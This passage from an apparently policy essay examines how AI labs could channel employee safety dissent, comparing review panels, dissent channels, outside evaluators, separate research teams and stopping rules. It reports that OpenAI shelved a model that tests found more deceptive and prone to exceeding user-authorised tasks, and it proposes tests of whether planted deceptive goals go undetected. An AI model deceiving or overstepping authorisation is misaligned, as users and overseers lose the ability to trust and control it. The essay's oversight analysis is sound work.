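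Hirschman treated exit and voice as alternatives, but at OpenAI in 2023 the staff's demand to reinstate Sam Altman succeeded because about 700 employees who sided with him credibly threatened to leave. A lone safety researcher who threatens to leave has no such power. Anthropic's trust could face the same problem. If the directors it appoints ever removed Dario Amodei, employees could leave too, and the directors would have legal authority only over those who stayed.

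### A model that OpenAI did not release

Safety objections sometimes stop a release. On September 28, 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

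If the New York Times was right that executives had dismissed employees' warnings about oversight of testing, then in this case a failed test stopped a release and warnings from people did not. The model had to meet the test's standard, so nobody had to prove that it would cause a disaster. Thiokol's managers put that burden of proof on their engineers in 1986.

But OpenAI was under unusual pressure that month, after the break-ins and its promise to slow down, and the same test result might not have stopped a launch in a quieter year. OpenAI's loss was also limited, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in those seven weeks, or the new model may have passed for some other reason. Comparing both models' results on the same tests would help show which. Either way, the objection was to one model, and OpenAI could address it with more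 work.

### Which doubts a procedure can carry

Most of these procedures would help an engineer who wants two more months of testing, but few would help one who thinks nobody can make a large neural network safe.

| Procedure | Objection to a model or a decision | Objection to the approach |
|---|---|---|
| Review panel, as at the NRC | Strong, because someone must answer in writing | Possible, but managers committed to the approach decide |
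| Dissent Channel | Reaches the top, with no power to change anything | The same |
| Technical authority with its own budget | Strong, because it can refuse to approve a launch | Weak, unless its own engineers share the doubt |
| Confidential incident reports | Strong for events | Indirect, by collecting evidence that others can use |
| Review of compliance with a safety framework | Good if the lab has broken its own rules | None |
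| Outside evaluators | Good, if they can publish | Some, because they can say that the evidence for safety is inadequate |
| Board or trust that can dismiss the chief executive | Strong on paper | Strong on paper, but staff and investors can undo it |

Compliance reviews, which check whether a lab follows its safety framework, are the clearest example of a procedure that can miss objections to the lab's technical approach. Homewood and colleagues distinguish them from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework would keep people safe even if the lab followed it perfectly. An objection to the approach concerns adequacy, so a compliance reviewer could agree with all of it and still find the lab fully compliant.

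Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposed a better channel for dissent in a hypothetical government project to build AGI. The channel would have to resolve each concern, not just record it, and a surrogate would argue the case so that the dissenter could stay anonymous. The surrogate might lack the conviction that made sincere dissenters effective in Nemeth's experiments, but would be speaking for someone who has it. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommended giving each line of safety research its own team, because nobody yet knows which will work.

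A lab could apply the same idea to the approach itself and fund a team to pursue a different kind of AI. Kuhn argued that scientists rarely listen to a critic who has no alternative to offer, and such a team could develop one. FAIR, the nearest thing to a trial of this, lost its independence when Meta fell behind its rivals, so a separate team would need secure funding. NASA addressed this problem by taking control of the money away from the programme manager. A lab could similarly commit a fixed sum for, say, five years, under trustees whom the chief executive could not overrule. The sum would have to be large, because some methods show their advantages only at scale.

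Separate teams can also be wrong. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, reassess Soviet military power using the same secret evidence as its own analysts. Officials had chosen experts who already thought the CIA was too complacent, and the group's estimates of several Soviet weapons proved far too high. A team that rejects scaling could overstate the dangers of scaling in the same way, and would have its own method to defend, so the lab would need judges who belonged to neither side.

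None of this helps an employee who thinks that every known method is too dangerous, since there is no rival project to fund. Addressing that objection requires a rule for when to stop. Anthropic's founders said they would sound the alarm if safety turned out to be close to unsolvable, but they did not say what evidence would persuade them or who would judge it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests setting measures of progress on problems such as deception, and giving a board of technical experts binding authority over the training of new models. A lab could commit in writing now to stop training larger models if, by a certain date, outside testers can still plant a deceptive goal in a model without the lab's safety team finding it. An employee who doubted the whole approach could then argue about test results rather than philosophy, without first having to persuade colleagues to give up their life's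 work.
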